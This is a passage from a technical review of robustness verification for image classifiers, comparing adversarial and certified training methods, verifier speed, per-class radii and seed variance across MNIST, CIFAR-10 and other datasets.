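To compare two networks, they advise measuring more pictures until the two confidence intervals no longer overlap. This saves computing when the networks are very different, but it raises the risk of a false winner, because the intervals might separate by chance after any added picture. The experiments tested each sample size on its own, so they didn't measure that risk. Fixing the number of pictures in advance, or using wider intervals that allow for repeated checks, would control it.

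## Adversarial and certified training under faster verifiers, 2020 to 2026

The fourfold increase in distance that Reluplex measured after adversarial training was based on 35 distances from at most ten pictures. Bosman and colleagues made the same comparison with whole distributions of radii, using up to 100 test pictures per network. Radii grew after adversarial training on every network where the verifier could resolve most of the queries. For the other networks, the measurements give only intervals, several of which overlap.

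### Radii on fully connected MNIST networks

The researchers chose the two networks with the lowest and highest median radius, nn and relu_4_1024. They trained each design two more times, once on examples made by the one-step attack at an epsilon of 0.2 and once on PGD examples at 0.3.

| Network | Training | Test accuracy | Mean radius, test | Smallest radius, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nn | Conventional | 75.7% | 0.031 | 0.001 |
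| nn | One-step, 0.2 | 91.0% | 0.174 | 0.007 |
| nn | PGD, 0.3 | 80.2% | 0.268 | 0.007 |
| relu_4_1024 | Conventional | 94.1% | 0.073 | 0.005 |
| relu_4_1024 | One-step, 0.2 | 97.8% | 0.223 | 0.017 |
| relu_4_1024 | PGD, 0.3 | 78.2% | 0.290 | 0.007 |

The mean rose three- to fourfold on relu_4_1024 and six- to ninefold on nn. These increases are real measurements, because the average gap between the proved radius and the nearest known adversarial example was at most 0.003. (The conventional means are slightly higher than the 0.027 and 0.068 that the same researchers give elsewhere, but this doesn't affect the comparison.) Some of the gain on nn may come from better training in general, because the researchers tuned the settings of the new networks, while the conventional version was an existing network with very poor accuracy for MNIST.

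Bosman and colleagues were surprised that the whole distribution moved, not only the most fragile pictures. The most fragile pictures may even have moved least. On relu_4_1024, PGD training added 0.217 to the mean radius, but the smallest test radius rose only from 0.005 to 0.007, a single step of the search grid. A minimum depends on one picture, so this is weak evidence about the fragile pictures as a group. Still, a network with an average radius of 74 grey levels can have a test picture that fails at about two. The researchers compared distributions and didn't follow individual pictures from one network to the next, so a higher curve doesn't mean that every picture gained.

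The means also leave out misclassified pictures, and PGD training produced many of those. relu_4_1024 classified all 100 test pictures correctly after one-step training but only 77 after PGD training. If a misclassified picture counts as having a radius of zero, both versions have a mean radius of 0.223.

The two networks still behave very differently under a PGD attack on the full test set. The network trained with the one-step attack classified 64.7% of images correctly at an epsilon of 0.2 and 15.4% at 0.3, while the PGD-trained network classified 68.0% and 63.2% correctly. Each network seems to resist attacks up to about its training epsilon and not much further. Because the two training epsilons differed, the experiment can't show which kind of training works better.

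Adversarial training also changed the shape of the distribution of radii. The radii on both conventional networks had passed the test for a log-normal distribution, but the test-set radii failed it after either kind of adversarial training. After PGD training, the mean radius on relu_4_1024 was 0.283 above the smallest radius and only 0.109 below the end of the search grid, so the long tail was probably toward small radii, whereas a log-normal distribution has its long tail toward large values.

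### Where the radii are only intervals

The traffic-sign networks and the convolutional MNIST networks were harder to verify. In many searches, timeouts or memory failures left questions open between the largest epsilon proved safe and the smallest known to fail. Adding the average gap to the average proved radius gives an upper limit on the mean:

| Network | Training | Test accuracy | Mean radius, test | Searches left open |
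|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, 6 × 256 | Conventional | 80.0% | 0.008 to 0.013 | 25% |
| | One-step | 60.4% | 0.023 to 0.042 | 66% |
| | PGD | 61.3% | 0.027 to 0.032 | 67% |
| Traffic signs, 7 × 1024 | Conventional | 79.4% | 0.007 to 0.017 | 63% |
| | One-step | 58.6% | 0.014 to 0.042 | 76% |
| | PGD | 67.3% | 0.015 to 0.044 | 85% |
| MNIST, convSmall | Conventional | 98.3% | 0.138 to 0.150 | 76% |
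| | DiffAI | 97.7% | 0.149 to 0.155 | 73% |
| | PGD | 99.0% | 0.159 to 0.196 | 98% |
| MNIST, convMedG | Conventional | 98.6% | 0.127 to 0.143 | 78% |
| | PGD, 0.1 | 99.1% | 0.133 to 0.186 | 99% |
| | PGD, 0.3 | 98.8% | 0.288 to 0.324 | 100% |

(DiffAI is an early form of certified training, although Bosman and colleagues group it with the adversarial methods.)

Two of these comparisons are clear. On the smaller traffic-sign network, adversarial training raised the mean radius from at most 0.013 to at least 0.023 but lowered accuracy by almost 20 points. On convMedG, PGD training at epsilon 0.3 at least doubled the mean radius, even though every search on that network left a question unresolved. convMedG also lost no accuracy, while relu_4_1024 lost about 16 points under PGD training at the same epsilon, so the accuracy lost in gaining robustness depends heavily on the network's design.

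The intervals for the larger traffic-sign network overlap. Bosman and colleagues judged from their plots that its radii had grown, which is plausible, but the averages are also consistent with no change. The same is true of convMedG after training at 0.1 and of convSmall after DiffAI training. PGD training on convSmall raised the mean by at least 0.009, a small increase for samples of about 100 images. The researchers' conclusions about these networks are inconsistent. They first report no significant improvement except on convMedG at 0.3, then report a significant difference in every case except DiffAI.

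On traffic signs, the distribution's shape seemed to change in the opposite direction from MNIST. The conventional networks failed the log-normal test. After both kinds of adversarial training, the smaller network passed, while the larger one passed on some sets of pictures and failed on others. But with two thirds of the searches unfinished, the test was checking the shape of lower bounds, which was also the flaw in the 2020 report of normal distributions.

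The CIFAR-10 results were even less informative. On a fully connected network, the verifier resolved no queries for 30% of the images after conventional training, 51% after one-step training and 62% after PGD training. The remaining images are presumably easier to verify, so their average and the shape of their distribution are poor guides to the test set. The researchers left these networks out of their analysis.

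### Why verification became slower

In 2017, Reluplex had finished more than twice as many L-infinity searches on the adversarially trained network as on the conventional one. Bosman and colleagues found the opposite. Their count of questions that ran past the one-hour limit covers both training and test pictures:

| Network | Training | Timeouts | Hours per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| nn | Conventional | 3 | 1.1 |
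| | One-step | 209 | 5.4 |
| | PGD | 178 | 4.7 |
| relu_4_1024 | Conventional | 40 | 5.0 |
| | One-step | 548 | 8.3 |
| | PGD | 227 | 5.7 |
| convSmall | Conventional | 484 | 2.7 |
| | DiffAI | 156 | 0.8 |
| | PGD | 1,884 | 10.1 |

Timeouts on nn rose by factors of about 70 and 59, but from a base of only three, and the running time per picture rose only four- to fivefold. On relu_4_1024, PGD training barely changed the running time.

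The verifier had to handle larger epsilons after PGD training, which probably explains part of the increase. The last queries in a search typically test an epsilon of about 0.03 on the conventional network and about 0.27 on the PGD-trained one, and the larger epsilon leaves many more ReLUs undecided. A network can therefore take longer to measure even if it is easier to verify at any given epsilon.

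Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, found evidence for the first half of that explanation. They gave MNIST networks 50 randomly perturbed copies of each image and counted the ReLUs that were on for some copies and off for others. At the same epsilon, adversarially trained networks had far fewer of these ReLUs than conventional ones, and networks with certified training had fewer still. In one pair of networks trained and tested at epsilon 0.1, the one with certified training had about a third as many as the adversarially trained one. These counts are lower bounds, because a random sample can miss ReLUs that rarely switch.

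This can't be the full explanation, because the distances in the Reluplex experiment had also quadrupled and yet more of the searches finished. The experiments differed in other ways that might matter. The 2017 network had 72 ReLUs and nn has 512, so many more units can be undecided in nn. The conventional network of 2017 was already hard for Reluplex, with 52 of 90 searches unfinished, while the conventional nn was easy for the newer verifier. Training details may matter too, since Xiao and colleagues had cut the number of undecided ReLUs by two thirds just by adding a weight penalty. Running one verifier on both pairs of networks, first at equal epsilons and then at equal fractions of each picture's radius, would separate these explanations.

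Certified training is mainly meant to make networks easy to verify. On convSmall, DiffAI cut timeouts and running time by more than two thirds each, even though the radii were about as large as before or larger.

### Training on interval bounds

Most certified training since 2020 uses *interval bound propagation*, which follows a range of possible values through the network. Each pixel starts as an interval from epsilon below its value to epsilon above it. At every layer, the method computes a new centre and half-width for each unit's input:

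- new centre = weights × old centres + constant
- new half-width = absolute values of the weights × old half-widths

It then applies the ReLU to both ends of the interval and continues to the next layer. The last layer gives a lower bound on the margin over each wrong class. Training computes the loss from these lower bounds instead of the real margins, so the loss falls only when the network becomes provably more robust. Epsilon usually starts at zero and rises slowly, because training tends to become unstable otherwise.

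The quick proof for the two-input network in the first section used an interval bound. It put the lowest margin at 1 − 4 × epsilon, when the true value is 1 − 2 × epsilon. At an epsilon of 0.4, the true lowest margin is 0.2, so the input is robust. The interval bound is −0.6, so training on that bound would penalise the network as if it had made a clear mistake.

Intervals work best for training in practice, even though tighter bounds exist, such as the one Wong and Kolter used. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which changes less smoothly with the weights under tighter bounds and is therefore harder to minimise. Interval training also brings the intervals close to the true range of outputs, but only by strongly constraining the weights, which reduces ordinary accuracy.

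Later methods relax the constraint by mixing intervals with an attack:

- *SABR* runs PGD to find a damaging change, then computes interval bounds only for a small box around it.
- *TAPS* uses intervals for the first part of the network and PGD for the rest, so that the overestimate of one partly cancels the underestimate of the other.
- *MTL-IBP* adds the loss on a PGD example to the loss from the interval bound, each with a chosen weight.
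- *CC-IBP* mixes the margins themselves. In the example above, giving the interval bound a weight of 0.1 produces 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.12, a positive margin that training has much less reason to correct.

None of these mixed losses is a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss, so any guarantee has to come from running a complete verifier after training. That became practical only once verifiers were fast enough to check 10,000 images on networks of this size.

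### How robust the certified networks are

Mao and colleagues used the main methods to retrain networks of one seven-layer convolutional design, then verified them with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, used the same kind of network and a limit of 600 seconds. His method, *CC-Dist*, adds a term to CC-IBP that trains the network to match the output of the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained "teacher". True robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack.

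| Pictures, epsilon | Training | Source | Ordinary | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Interval | Mao and colleagues | 98.87% | 98.27% | 98.26% |
| | TAPS | Mao and colleagues | 99.16% | 98.58% | 98.52% |
| | PGD | Mao and colleagues | 99.47% | 98.97% | 0 of 10 pictures |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Interval | Mao and colleagues | 98.54% | 94.30% | 93.80% |
| | TAPS | Mao and colleagues | 98.56% | 94.66% | 93.95% |
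| | PGD | Mao and colleagues | 99.43% | 93.83% | 0 of 10 pictures |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Interval | Mao and colleagues | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% |
| | MTL-IBP | Mao and colleagues | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |
| | CC-Dist | De Palma | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% |
| | PGD | De Palma | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% of 500 pictures |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Interval | Mao and colleagues | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% |
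| | MTL-IBP | Mao and colleagues | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |
| | CC-Dist | De Palma | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% |
| | PGD | De Palma | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% of 500 pictures |

For the interval-trained network at 0.1 on MNIST, the two figures differ by one picture out of 10,000, so the true value is 98.26% or 98.27%. The interval-trained CIFAR-10 networks have 11 unsettled pictures at 2/255 and 20 at 8/255. The looser methods leave more pictures unsettled, with 328 for the MTL-IBP network at 2/255.

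Robustness has improved a great deal since the first exact error rates were measured. On MNIST, with perturbations of up to 0.3, the certified network of 2017 had an adversarial error of 25.79%, while these networks have about 6%. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 2/255, the error has fallen from about 50% to at most 36%.

Certified training lowers ordinary accuracy slightly on MNIST and substantially on CIFAR-10. A conventional network of the same design classifies 99.50% of MNIST correctly, and certified training reduces that by less than one point at either epsilon. On CIFAR-10 the conventional network reaches 91.27%. MTL-IBP lowers that by 12 points at 2/255 and 37 points at 8/255, while PGD training lowers it by about 13 points at 8/255.

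PGD-trained networks look more robust than the certified ones on CIFAR-10, but it is unclear how much of that advantage is real, because the verifier could prove almost nothing. The CIFAR-10 figures come from 500 pictures and are much firmer than the MNIST result, which comes from ten pictures per network and is compatible with a certifiable share of up to a quarter. On MNIST at 0.3, the TAPS network is certainly more robust than the PGD network. The verifier proved the TAPS network robust on 93.95% of pictures, while an attack showed that the PGD network is robust on at most 93.83%. The difference is at least 12 pictures, small enough that another random seed might reverse the ranking.

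### How much the newer methods add

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos suspected that older methods looked worse mainly because nobody had tuned them properly. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), they tried 300 combinations of settings for each method at each epsilon and kept those that no other combination beat in both ordinary and certified accuracy.

At the larger epsilons, plain interval training reached about the same certified accuracy as the newer MTL-IBP. On MNIST at 0.3, interval training reached 98.52% ordinary and 94.00% certified accuracy, while MTL-IBP reached 98.66% and 93.73%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, interval training reached 50.98% and 35.35%, while MTL-IBP reached 54.18% and 35.27%, a gain of about three points in ordinary accuracy and none in certified accuracy. MTL-IBP had a large advantage at 2/255, with 79.87% and 64.54% against 69.18% and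 55.99% for interval training.

Verification is also hardest at the smaller epsilon. Ladner and colleagues list a CIFAR-10 network, trained with MTL-IBP for 2/255, that has 83.54% ordinary accuracy and 66.04% certified accuracy. Another 6.58% of the questions went unanswered, so its true robust accuracy could be as high as 72.62%. For a network of the same design trained for 8/255, only 1.34% went unanswered. This is probably because the best networks for small epsilons are trained with very little weight on the interval bound. Mao and colleagues found that intervals are extremely loose on such networks and much tighter on those trained for large epsilons.

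More computing time doesn't help much in choosing between methods. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit per CIFAR-10 image from 1,000 seconds to 100, the total time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 fell from 1,311 hours to 208, and the same configurations still performed best.

Kaulen and colleagues also confirmed that most published results, including their own main ones, are biased because researchers usually choose their settings by looking at the test set. When they chose settings on a separate fifth of the training pictures instead, the results were worse for every method at 2/255 and nearly always worse at 8/255. A certified accuracy of 64% is still proved for those 10,000 test pictures, but the network would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. De Palma's figures are more reliable in one respect, because he averaged them over six training runs. At 2/255, imitating the teacher raised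 certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%, and the 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap.

### Whether every counterexample is an error

All these figures depend on the assumption that the original label is still correct after the picture is changed, which can't be true at every epsilon. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (2025), Afzal, Gupta and colleagues examined how often a verifier's counterexample really looks like the class the network gave it. They call such a counterexample a false positive.

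They ran α,β-CROWN on three conventional MNIST networks at epsilons of 0.03 and 0.05, and on three robustly trained CIFAR-10 networks at 0.03. This produced thousands of counterexamples, so they used other networks for most of the labelling. They counted a label as reasonable if at least three of nine MNIST networks, or four of thirteen CIFAR-10 networks, predicted it. They then checked by eye the counterexamples for one MNIST network and one CIFAR-10 network, both at 0.03.

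On the MNIST network, net_256x2, the panel of networks had accepted 48 of 695 counterexamples as reasonable. The human check rejected 13 of those and added 44 that the panel had missed, for a total of 79, or 11.4%. The paper prints 12.86%, which doesn't match its own counts. On the CIFAR-10 network, the total was 35 of 615, or 5.7%. The CIFAR-10 figure applies almost directly to the results above, because 0.03 is practically the same as 8/255. The paper gives no figures for agreement between judges, and people may well disagree about handwritten digits.

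By the panel's count, the share of counterexamples that were false positives fell at the larger epsilon on all three MNIST networks, for example from 6.9% to 5.6% on net_256x2. It fell because the number of counterexamples grew while the number of false positives hardly changed. Most of the false positives were probably digits that were ambiguous to begin with, such as a 4 that could pass for a 9, and that already failed at the smaller epsilon.

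A false positive doesn't make the network robust on that picture, because a counterexample with a less reasonable label may lie within the same epsilon. Afzal and colleagues tested this by setting the verifier to ignore any class that the panel considered reasonable for the original picture. On net_256x2 at 0.03, the number of pictures with a counterexample fell only from 695 to 682, and the number proved robust rose from 294 to 307. Allowing for ambiguous digits changed the verdict on about 1% of the pictures, far less than one would expect from the 11.4%.

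Nothing in that study reaches 0.3, the epsilon at which the best MNIST networks are certified. A change of that size can brighten a black background to 0.3 and darken a white stroke to 0.7, so the stroke still stands out, but the grey pixels at its edges can become lighter or darker, which may close a gap or open one. The certificates are partly reassuring. If a network is proved robust at 0.3 on two pictures with different labels, no changed picture can lie within 0.3 of both, because the network would have to assign it two labels. So for about 94% of the test digits, a change of 0.3 can't produce a picture that is equally close to another certified digit of a different class.

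The other 6% are largely the same pictures from one network to the next. Mao and colleagues compared six MNIST networks trained with different certified methods at 0.3 and found 452 test pictures that the verifier couldn't certify on any of them. If the failures had been independent, almost no picture would have failed on all six. Some of these digits may be hard to learn, and others may turn into a different digit within 0.3. Asking people to label the counterexamples for those 452 pictures would show how many of the remaining errors a better network could avoid.

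## Differences between classes and between equally accurate networks, 2024 to 2026

No certified network could be proved robust on 452 of the digits, which suggests that some pictures are fragile for almost any network. Fragility might then depend on what a picture shows, in which case a network's average radius could hide a class much easier to attack than the rest. Researchers first looked for differences between classes with attacks and later measured them with a complete verifier.

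### Classes under attack

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, attacked CIFAR-10 networks and counted the errors in each class. Cats were much more vulnerable than the other classes, even though the training set had the same number of pictures of each class. Adversarial training tended to widen the gaps between classes. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) also found that cats, along with deer, were the weakest classes under a 100-step PGD attack.

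Benz and colleagues attribute the differences between classes to the data. They conjecture that cats do badly because they share many features with dogs, which would affect any network. To support this, they compared how accuracy on unchanged pictures varied by class in networks of different designs. On a scale where 1 means an identical pattern, every pair of CIFAR-10 networks scored above 0.93. The two MNIST designs scored only 0.64, so the network seems to matter more for digits.

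Neither attacks nor accuracy on unchanged pictures can establish how far each class is from its adversarial examples. An attack may miss more of the vulnerable pictures in one class than in another, and accuracy can be similar even when the distances differ. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) gives an artificial example in which a classifier is about equally accurate on three classes, although one lies much closer to a decision boundary.

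### Radii digit by digit

The 2024 study by Bosman and colleagues, with its 100 training and 100 test pictures of each digit on three MNIST networks, also compared the digits with one another. Timeouts or memory failures affected about 2% of the searches. For each network, the researchers applied the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to the radii of every pair of digits. Ten digits make 45 pairs. The counts below are for the test pictures:

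| Network | Pairs that differ at the 5% level | Pairs that still differ after correction |
|---|---|---|
| relu_4_1024 | 36 of 45 | at least 26 |
| net_256x4 | 38 of 45 | at least 31 |
| mnist-net | 33 of 45 | at least 25 |

The correction is needed because the study contains more than 650 such tests, and about 33 of them would be significant at the 5% level even if no radii differed. Bosman and colleagues mention no correction. The last column uses a threshold of 0.0011 (5% divided by 45) and counts only the p-values that the study reports as 0.000.

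Most of the differences, 82 of 135, remain significant, and they are large. With roughly 97 pictures per digit, a p-value that small requires a gap of at least about 0.29 between the two digits' cumulative curves. For each of those 82 pairs, the network's robust accuracy in this sample was therefore at least about 29 points higher on one digit than on the other at some epsilon.

Accuracy is a poor indicator of these differences between classes. Mnist-net classifies 99.0% of zeros and 98.8% of ones correctly, but the radii of the two classes clearly differ. It is therefore a real case of the pattern in the artificial example from 2020.

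The radii of zeros differ significantly from those of every other digit on relu_4_1024 and net_256x4, and from those of every digit except 8 on mnist-net. The other differences between digits vary by network. For example, the radii of eights are statistically indistinguishable from those of zeros on mnist-net and from those of twos and fours on relu_4_1024, but they differ significantly from those of every other digit on net_256x4.

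Bosman and colleagues report that a network can be more robust than another on one digit and less robust on a different one, so the choice between two networks can depend on the digit. On the first 100 test pictures, relu_4_1024 and net_256x4 had almost the same mean radius. In the larger sample, their radii differed significantly on all ten digits, and on nine of them after a correction for ten tests. Some of these differences may be in the spread of the radii, since relu_4_1024 has many pictures with very small radii.

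Splitting the pictures by digit also reveals differences between training and test pictures that are only partly visible in the overall distributions. Of the 30 comparisons (ten digits on three networks), eight are significant, while chance alone would produce one or two. Only the differences for digit 1 on mnist-net and digit 3 on net_256x4 remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The overall comparison on net_256x4 had found no significant difference.

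### From a 9 to each other digit

Bosman and colleagues point out that mistaking a 130 km/h speed limit sign for a stop sign is far more dangerous than mistaking it for a 120 km/h sign. An untargeted radius doesn't distinguish between such mistakes, so the team also measured targeted distances from pictures of a 9 to each of the other nine digits. They tested only nines to save computing time, and searched up to an epsilon of 0.8.

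Bosman and colleagues chose the 9 because they concluded from *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) that the error for nines varied most with the target digit. Zhang and Evans had trained an MNIST network with Wong and Kolter's certified method. For every pair of digits, they computed the share of test pictures for which a quick proof couldn't rule out a change from the first digit to the second. Based on these shares, which are upper bounds on the true error, other digits may show smaller differences between targets, although a certified network isn't a reliable guide to conventional ones.

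Nine targets make 36 pairs. On the test pictures, the distances to the two targets in a pair differed significantly for 33 pairs on relu_4_1024, 30 on net_256x4 and 29 on mnist-net. A better test might have found more, because the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test treats the two sets of distances as if they came from different pictures, when both came from the same pictures of nines.

The distance from a 9 to a 1 differed from the distance to every other target on all three networks. The distances to a 3 and to a 7 were about equal on relu_4_1024 and mnist-net, but not on net_256x4. The distances to a 6 varied much more on mnist-net than on relu_4_1024 and seemed to fall into three clusters, which Bosman and colleagues cannot yet explain.

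Training can change which mistakes are easy to cause. Zhang and Evans let the designer specify which mistakes matter, such as classifying a malicious program as harmless, and add a penalty to the training loss for inputs on which those mistakes can't be ruled out. This substantially reduced the number of such inputs, while ordinary accuracy stayed about the same. The training method in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* similarly raised accuracy under attack for cats and deer, while slightly lowering it for some of the stronger classes, so training can make cats less vulnerable even if the data make them hard to protect.

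### The same picture on twelve networks

A more direct way to separate the picture from the network is to measure the same picture on several networks. Bosman and colleagues did this for the 12 conventional MNIST networks in their 2025 study, using the *Spearman correlation*. For each pair of networks, it ranks the pictures from the smallest radius to the largest on each network and compares the ranks:

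correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of pictures. Suppose five pictures rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on one network and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on another. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24 ÷ 120 = 0.8. A correlation of 1 means the same order on both networks, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

| | Training pictures | Test pictures |
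|---|---|---|
| Average of 66 pairs | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Highest | 0.82 (relu_6_100 and relu_6_200) | 0.72 (net_256x4 and net_256x6) |
| Lowest | 0.18 (mnist-net and relu_4_1024) | 0.13 (mnist-net and relu_4_1024) |

Fragility appears to depend partly on the picture and partly on the network. In a simple model where a picture's rank is the sum of an effect shared by all networks and an effect specific to each network, the correlation between two networks equals the share of the variation that comes from the picture. Under this model, that share is about half among training pictures and two fifths among test pictures.

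The true shares may be somewhat higher, because the correlations leave out any picture that either network misclassifies, and such pictures are probably fragile on the other network too. But some of the shared effect may come from the class, since the correlation rises if some digits are more robust than others on both networks. Correlations within a single digit would separate the effect of the class from that of the individual picture, but the study doesn't report them.

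Correlations tend to be higher between networks of similar design, such as relu_6_100 and relu_6_200, which both have six layers and differ only in width. The least typical network is relu_4_1024, whose correlations with the other 11 average 0.25 on test pictures. Its lowest values, 0.18 and 0.13, are small enough to be chance results from fewer than 100 pictures, so mnist-net and relu_4_1024 may have no common order. The 2024 study plotted individual pictures for this pair and found little overlap in which sixes were easy to attack.

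Correlations were lower on test pictures than on training pictures for 61 of the 66 pairs. For relu_9_200 and relu_3_50, the correlation was 0.74 on training pictures and 0.27 on test pictures. Bosman and colleagues suggest that training on the same pictures makes networks similarly robust on them. That is plausible, but the 61 results are weaker evidence than 61 independent results would be, because every pair was tested on the same two sets of about 100 pictures. For a single pair, a fall from 0.55 to 0.39 could easily be due to chance.

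For the same picture, the verifier also sometimes found adversarial examples with different wrong classes on different networks.

### Equal accuracy with different radii

Some of the 12 networks are almost equally accurate and still have quite different radii:

| Networks | Test accuracy | Mean test radius |
|---|---|---|
| relu_9_100 and relu_9_200 | 95.6% and 95.6% | 0.057 and 0.067 |
| relu_3_100 and relu_6_200 | 96.8% and 96.9% | 0.057 and 0.067 |
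| mnist-net and net_256x4 | 97.8% and 97.6% | 0.038 and 0.067 |

The accuracies in the last row are averages of the ten per-digit accuracies in the 2024 study. Both studies report overall test accuracies of 99.6% and 99.0% for these two networks, but those figures can't be right, because mnist-net's accuracy is no higher than 99.0% on any digit and net_256x4's exceeds 99.0% only on ones.

These networks differ in design, and perhaps in details of their training, so the comparison doesn't show why the radii differ. One possible cause is chance. Training starts from random weights and usually goes through the pictures in random order. A number called the *seed* determines both, so two runs that differ only in the seed produce different networks.

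### Ten networks that differ only in the seed

In *Verifying Local Robustness of Pruned Safety-Critical Networks*, Le and Cao (2026) trained a small residual network (one in which some connections skip layers) on MNIST ten times, each time with a different seed. They did the same with photographs of the surface of Mars, where the task is to tell whether there is frost. They then ran α,β-CROWN on 100 pictures per network, with a limit of five minutes per picture. Their paper on the variance across seeds, mentioned in the first section, adds a second set of test pictures and correlates the ten results on the two sets.

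| Pictures | Epsilon | Mean certified accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds | Correlation between test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 0.989 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 0.986 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points | 0.966 |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points | 0.834 |
| Mars | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 points | 0.416 |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points | 0.311 |
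| Mars | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 points | 0.455 |
| Mars | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 points | 0.576 |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 0.733 |

Across the MNIST networks, the standard deviation was only 0.057 percentage points for ordinary accuracy but 28.9 points for certified accuracy at an epsilon of 0.007. The second figure is what we would expect if each network's certified accuracy were a random number between 0% and 100%.

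The contrast with ordinary accuracy comes partly from the experiment's design. Le and Cao stopped training each MNIST network once its test accuracy reached 99.4%, so the ten accuracies had to be close together. The networks are therefore well suited to showing that equal accuracy doesn't imply equal certified accuracy, but 0.057 points isn't a fair measure of how much accuracy normally varies with the seed.

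### A small shift at a steep point

Small differences in the radii could produce this wide spread. Mean certified accuracy falls by 59 points between 0.006 and 0.008, or about 30 points for each 0.001. A network whose radii were all 0.001 larger than average would therefore score about 30 points above average at 0.007, which is roughly one standard deviation.

Even 0.001 is probably too much, because averaging ten steep, offset curves gives a flatter curve. If the radii within each network follow a normal distribution and the seed only moves the whole distribution up or down, a typical shift of about 0.00085 fits the results fairly well. It gives standard deviations of about 21, 29 and 23 points at the three epsilons, against the measured 22.3, 28.9 and 20.5. The typical radius would be about 0.007, so the seed changes it by about 12%. That is a modest difference in radius, but it makes certified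 accuracy at 0.007 vary widely between seeds.

The same calculation gives a reason to doubt that these numbers describe true radii. The data fit only if two thirds of the radii within a network lie within about 12% of the median, but on mnist-net the middle two thirds run from about half the median to twice it. A typical radius of 0.007 would also be a quarter of the mean on nn, the least robust of the 12 conventional networks, and far below the means on the two convolutional ones.

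A more likely explanation is that α,β-CROWN ran out of time. Above a certain epsilon, the verifier may fail to finish a proof for almost every picture on a given network. Le and Cao don't report how many proofs timed out, so it is unclear how many of the unproved pictures had an adversarial example. They attribute a benefit from *pruning* (setting the smallest weights to zero) to a simpler search for the verifier. The seed may therefore affect how easy a network is to verify much more than how robust it is.

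Le and Cao don't say whether epsilon applies before or after they normalised the pictures, so its scale is uncertain too. On the usual pixel scale, an epsilon of 0.007 is 1.8 grey levels, but it is only about half a grey level if it applies after the usual MNIST normalisation, which divides pixel values by about 0.31. On the Mars photographs, even the largest epsilon, 0.0009, is less than a quarter of a grey level on the pixel scale, which is too small a change for an ordinary image file to store.

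### Whether a lucky seed stays lucky

A developer could train ten networks and keep the one with the highest certified accuracy. On MNIST this would work, since the networks that did well on one set of test pictures also did well on the other. On the Mars photographs, the correlation fell as low as 0.311, and Le and Cao conclude that an apparently good seed may not hold up on new pictures. (Elsewhere their paper gives the two correlations as 96.3% and 45.5%, without explaining the difference from its table. The second figure matches the Mars result at 0.0007, and the first may be a slip for 96.6%.)

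The low correlations don't show that the Mars networks behave erratically. They may simply be about equally good. Testing on 100 pictures produces some random variation by itself, with a standard deviation of about 4.9 points when certified accuracy is near 62%. If that variation is independent across networks and test sets, then

expected correlation = 1 − (random variation ÷ observed standard deviation)²

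For the Mars networks at epsilon 0.0006, this gives 1 − (4.9 ÷ 5.9)² = 0.31, and the measured value is 0.311. For MNIST at 0.007, it gives 0.97, close to the measured 0.986. The calculation assumes 100 pictures in each set, and it overstates the random variation if the same pictures tend to fail on every network. Still, most of the spread among the Mars networks at 0.0006 could be noise, in which case no seed makes a network notably more robust. With only ten networks, the correlation is also very uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval around 0.311 runs from about −0.4 to 0.8.

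### Comparing single networks

Le and Cao compared the spread across seeds with the improvements in certified accuracy reported in other papers, using figures of 8.5 and 9.85 points. On MNIST, the standard deviation was significantly larger than both. On the Mars photographs, the largest standard deviation, 11.8 points, was significantly larger than 8.5 but not than 9.85. They concluded that many published improvements are unconvincing, especially as none of the papers they surveyed reported uncertainty.

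That goes too far for networks with certified training. Le and Cao's networks were not trained for robustness, and they were tested at epsilons where certified accuracy was falling fastest. De Palma's six training runs on CIFAR-10 are a better guide. They separated two methods that were only 0.92 points apart, so the standard deviation across seeds, averaged over the two methods, must have been around half a point or less. A published gain of several points on such networks is therefore unlikely to be luck, but a gain of a few tenths could easily be if each method was trained only once.

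For conventional networks near a steep part of the curve, even ten seeds aren't enough to detect moderate differences. With a standard deviation of 28.9 points, the averages of two groups of ten independently trained networks would have to differ by about 27 points to be significant. In Le and Cao's own pruning results at 0.007, removing 40% of the weights in the convolutional layers raised mean certified accuracy on MNIST from 54.3% to 59.7%, and they report 40% to 50% as the best amount. An increase of 5.4 points is far too small to support that. (They pruned the same ten networks, so comparing each network with its own pruned version might give a clearer answer, but they report only averages.) The fall to 16.6% after removing 80% is too large to be chance.

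Radii are less sensitive to a small shift than certified accuracy at a single epsilon, so some comparisons between single networks are still reliable. PGD training raised the mean radius on relu_4_1024 about fourfold, which a seed effect of 12% couldn't explain. But if the seed typically moves the radii of networks like relu_9_100 and relu_9_200 by 12%, two networks of the same design would often differ by as much as these two do, with means of 0.057 and 0.067.

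## Whether confidence predicts true robustness, 2020 to 2026

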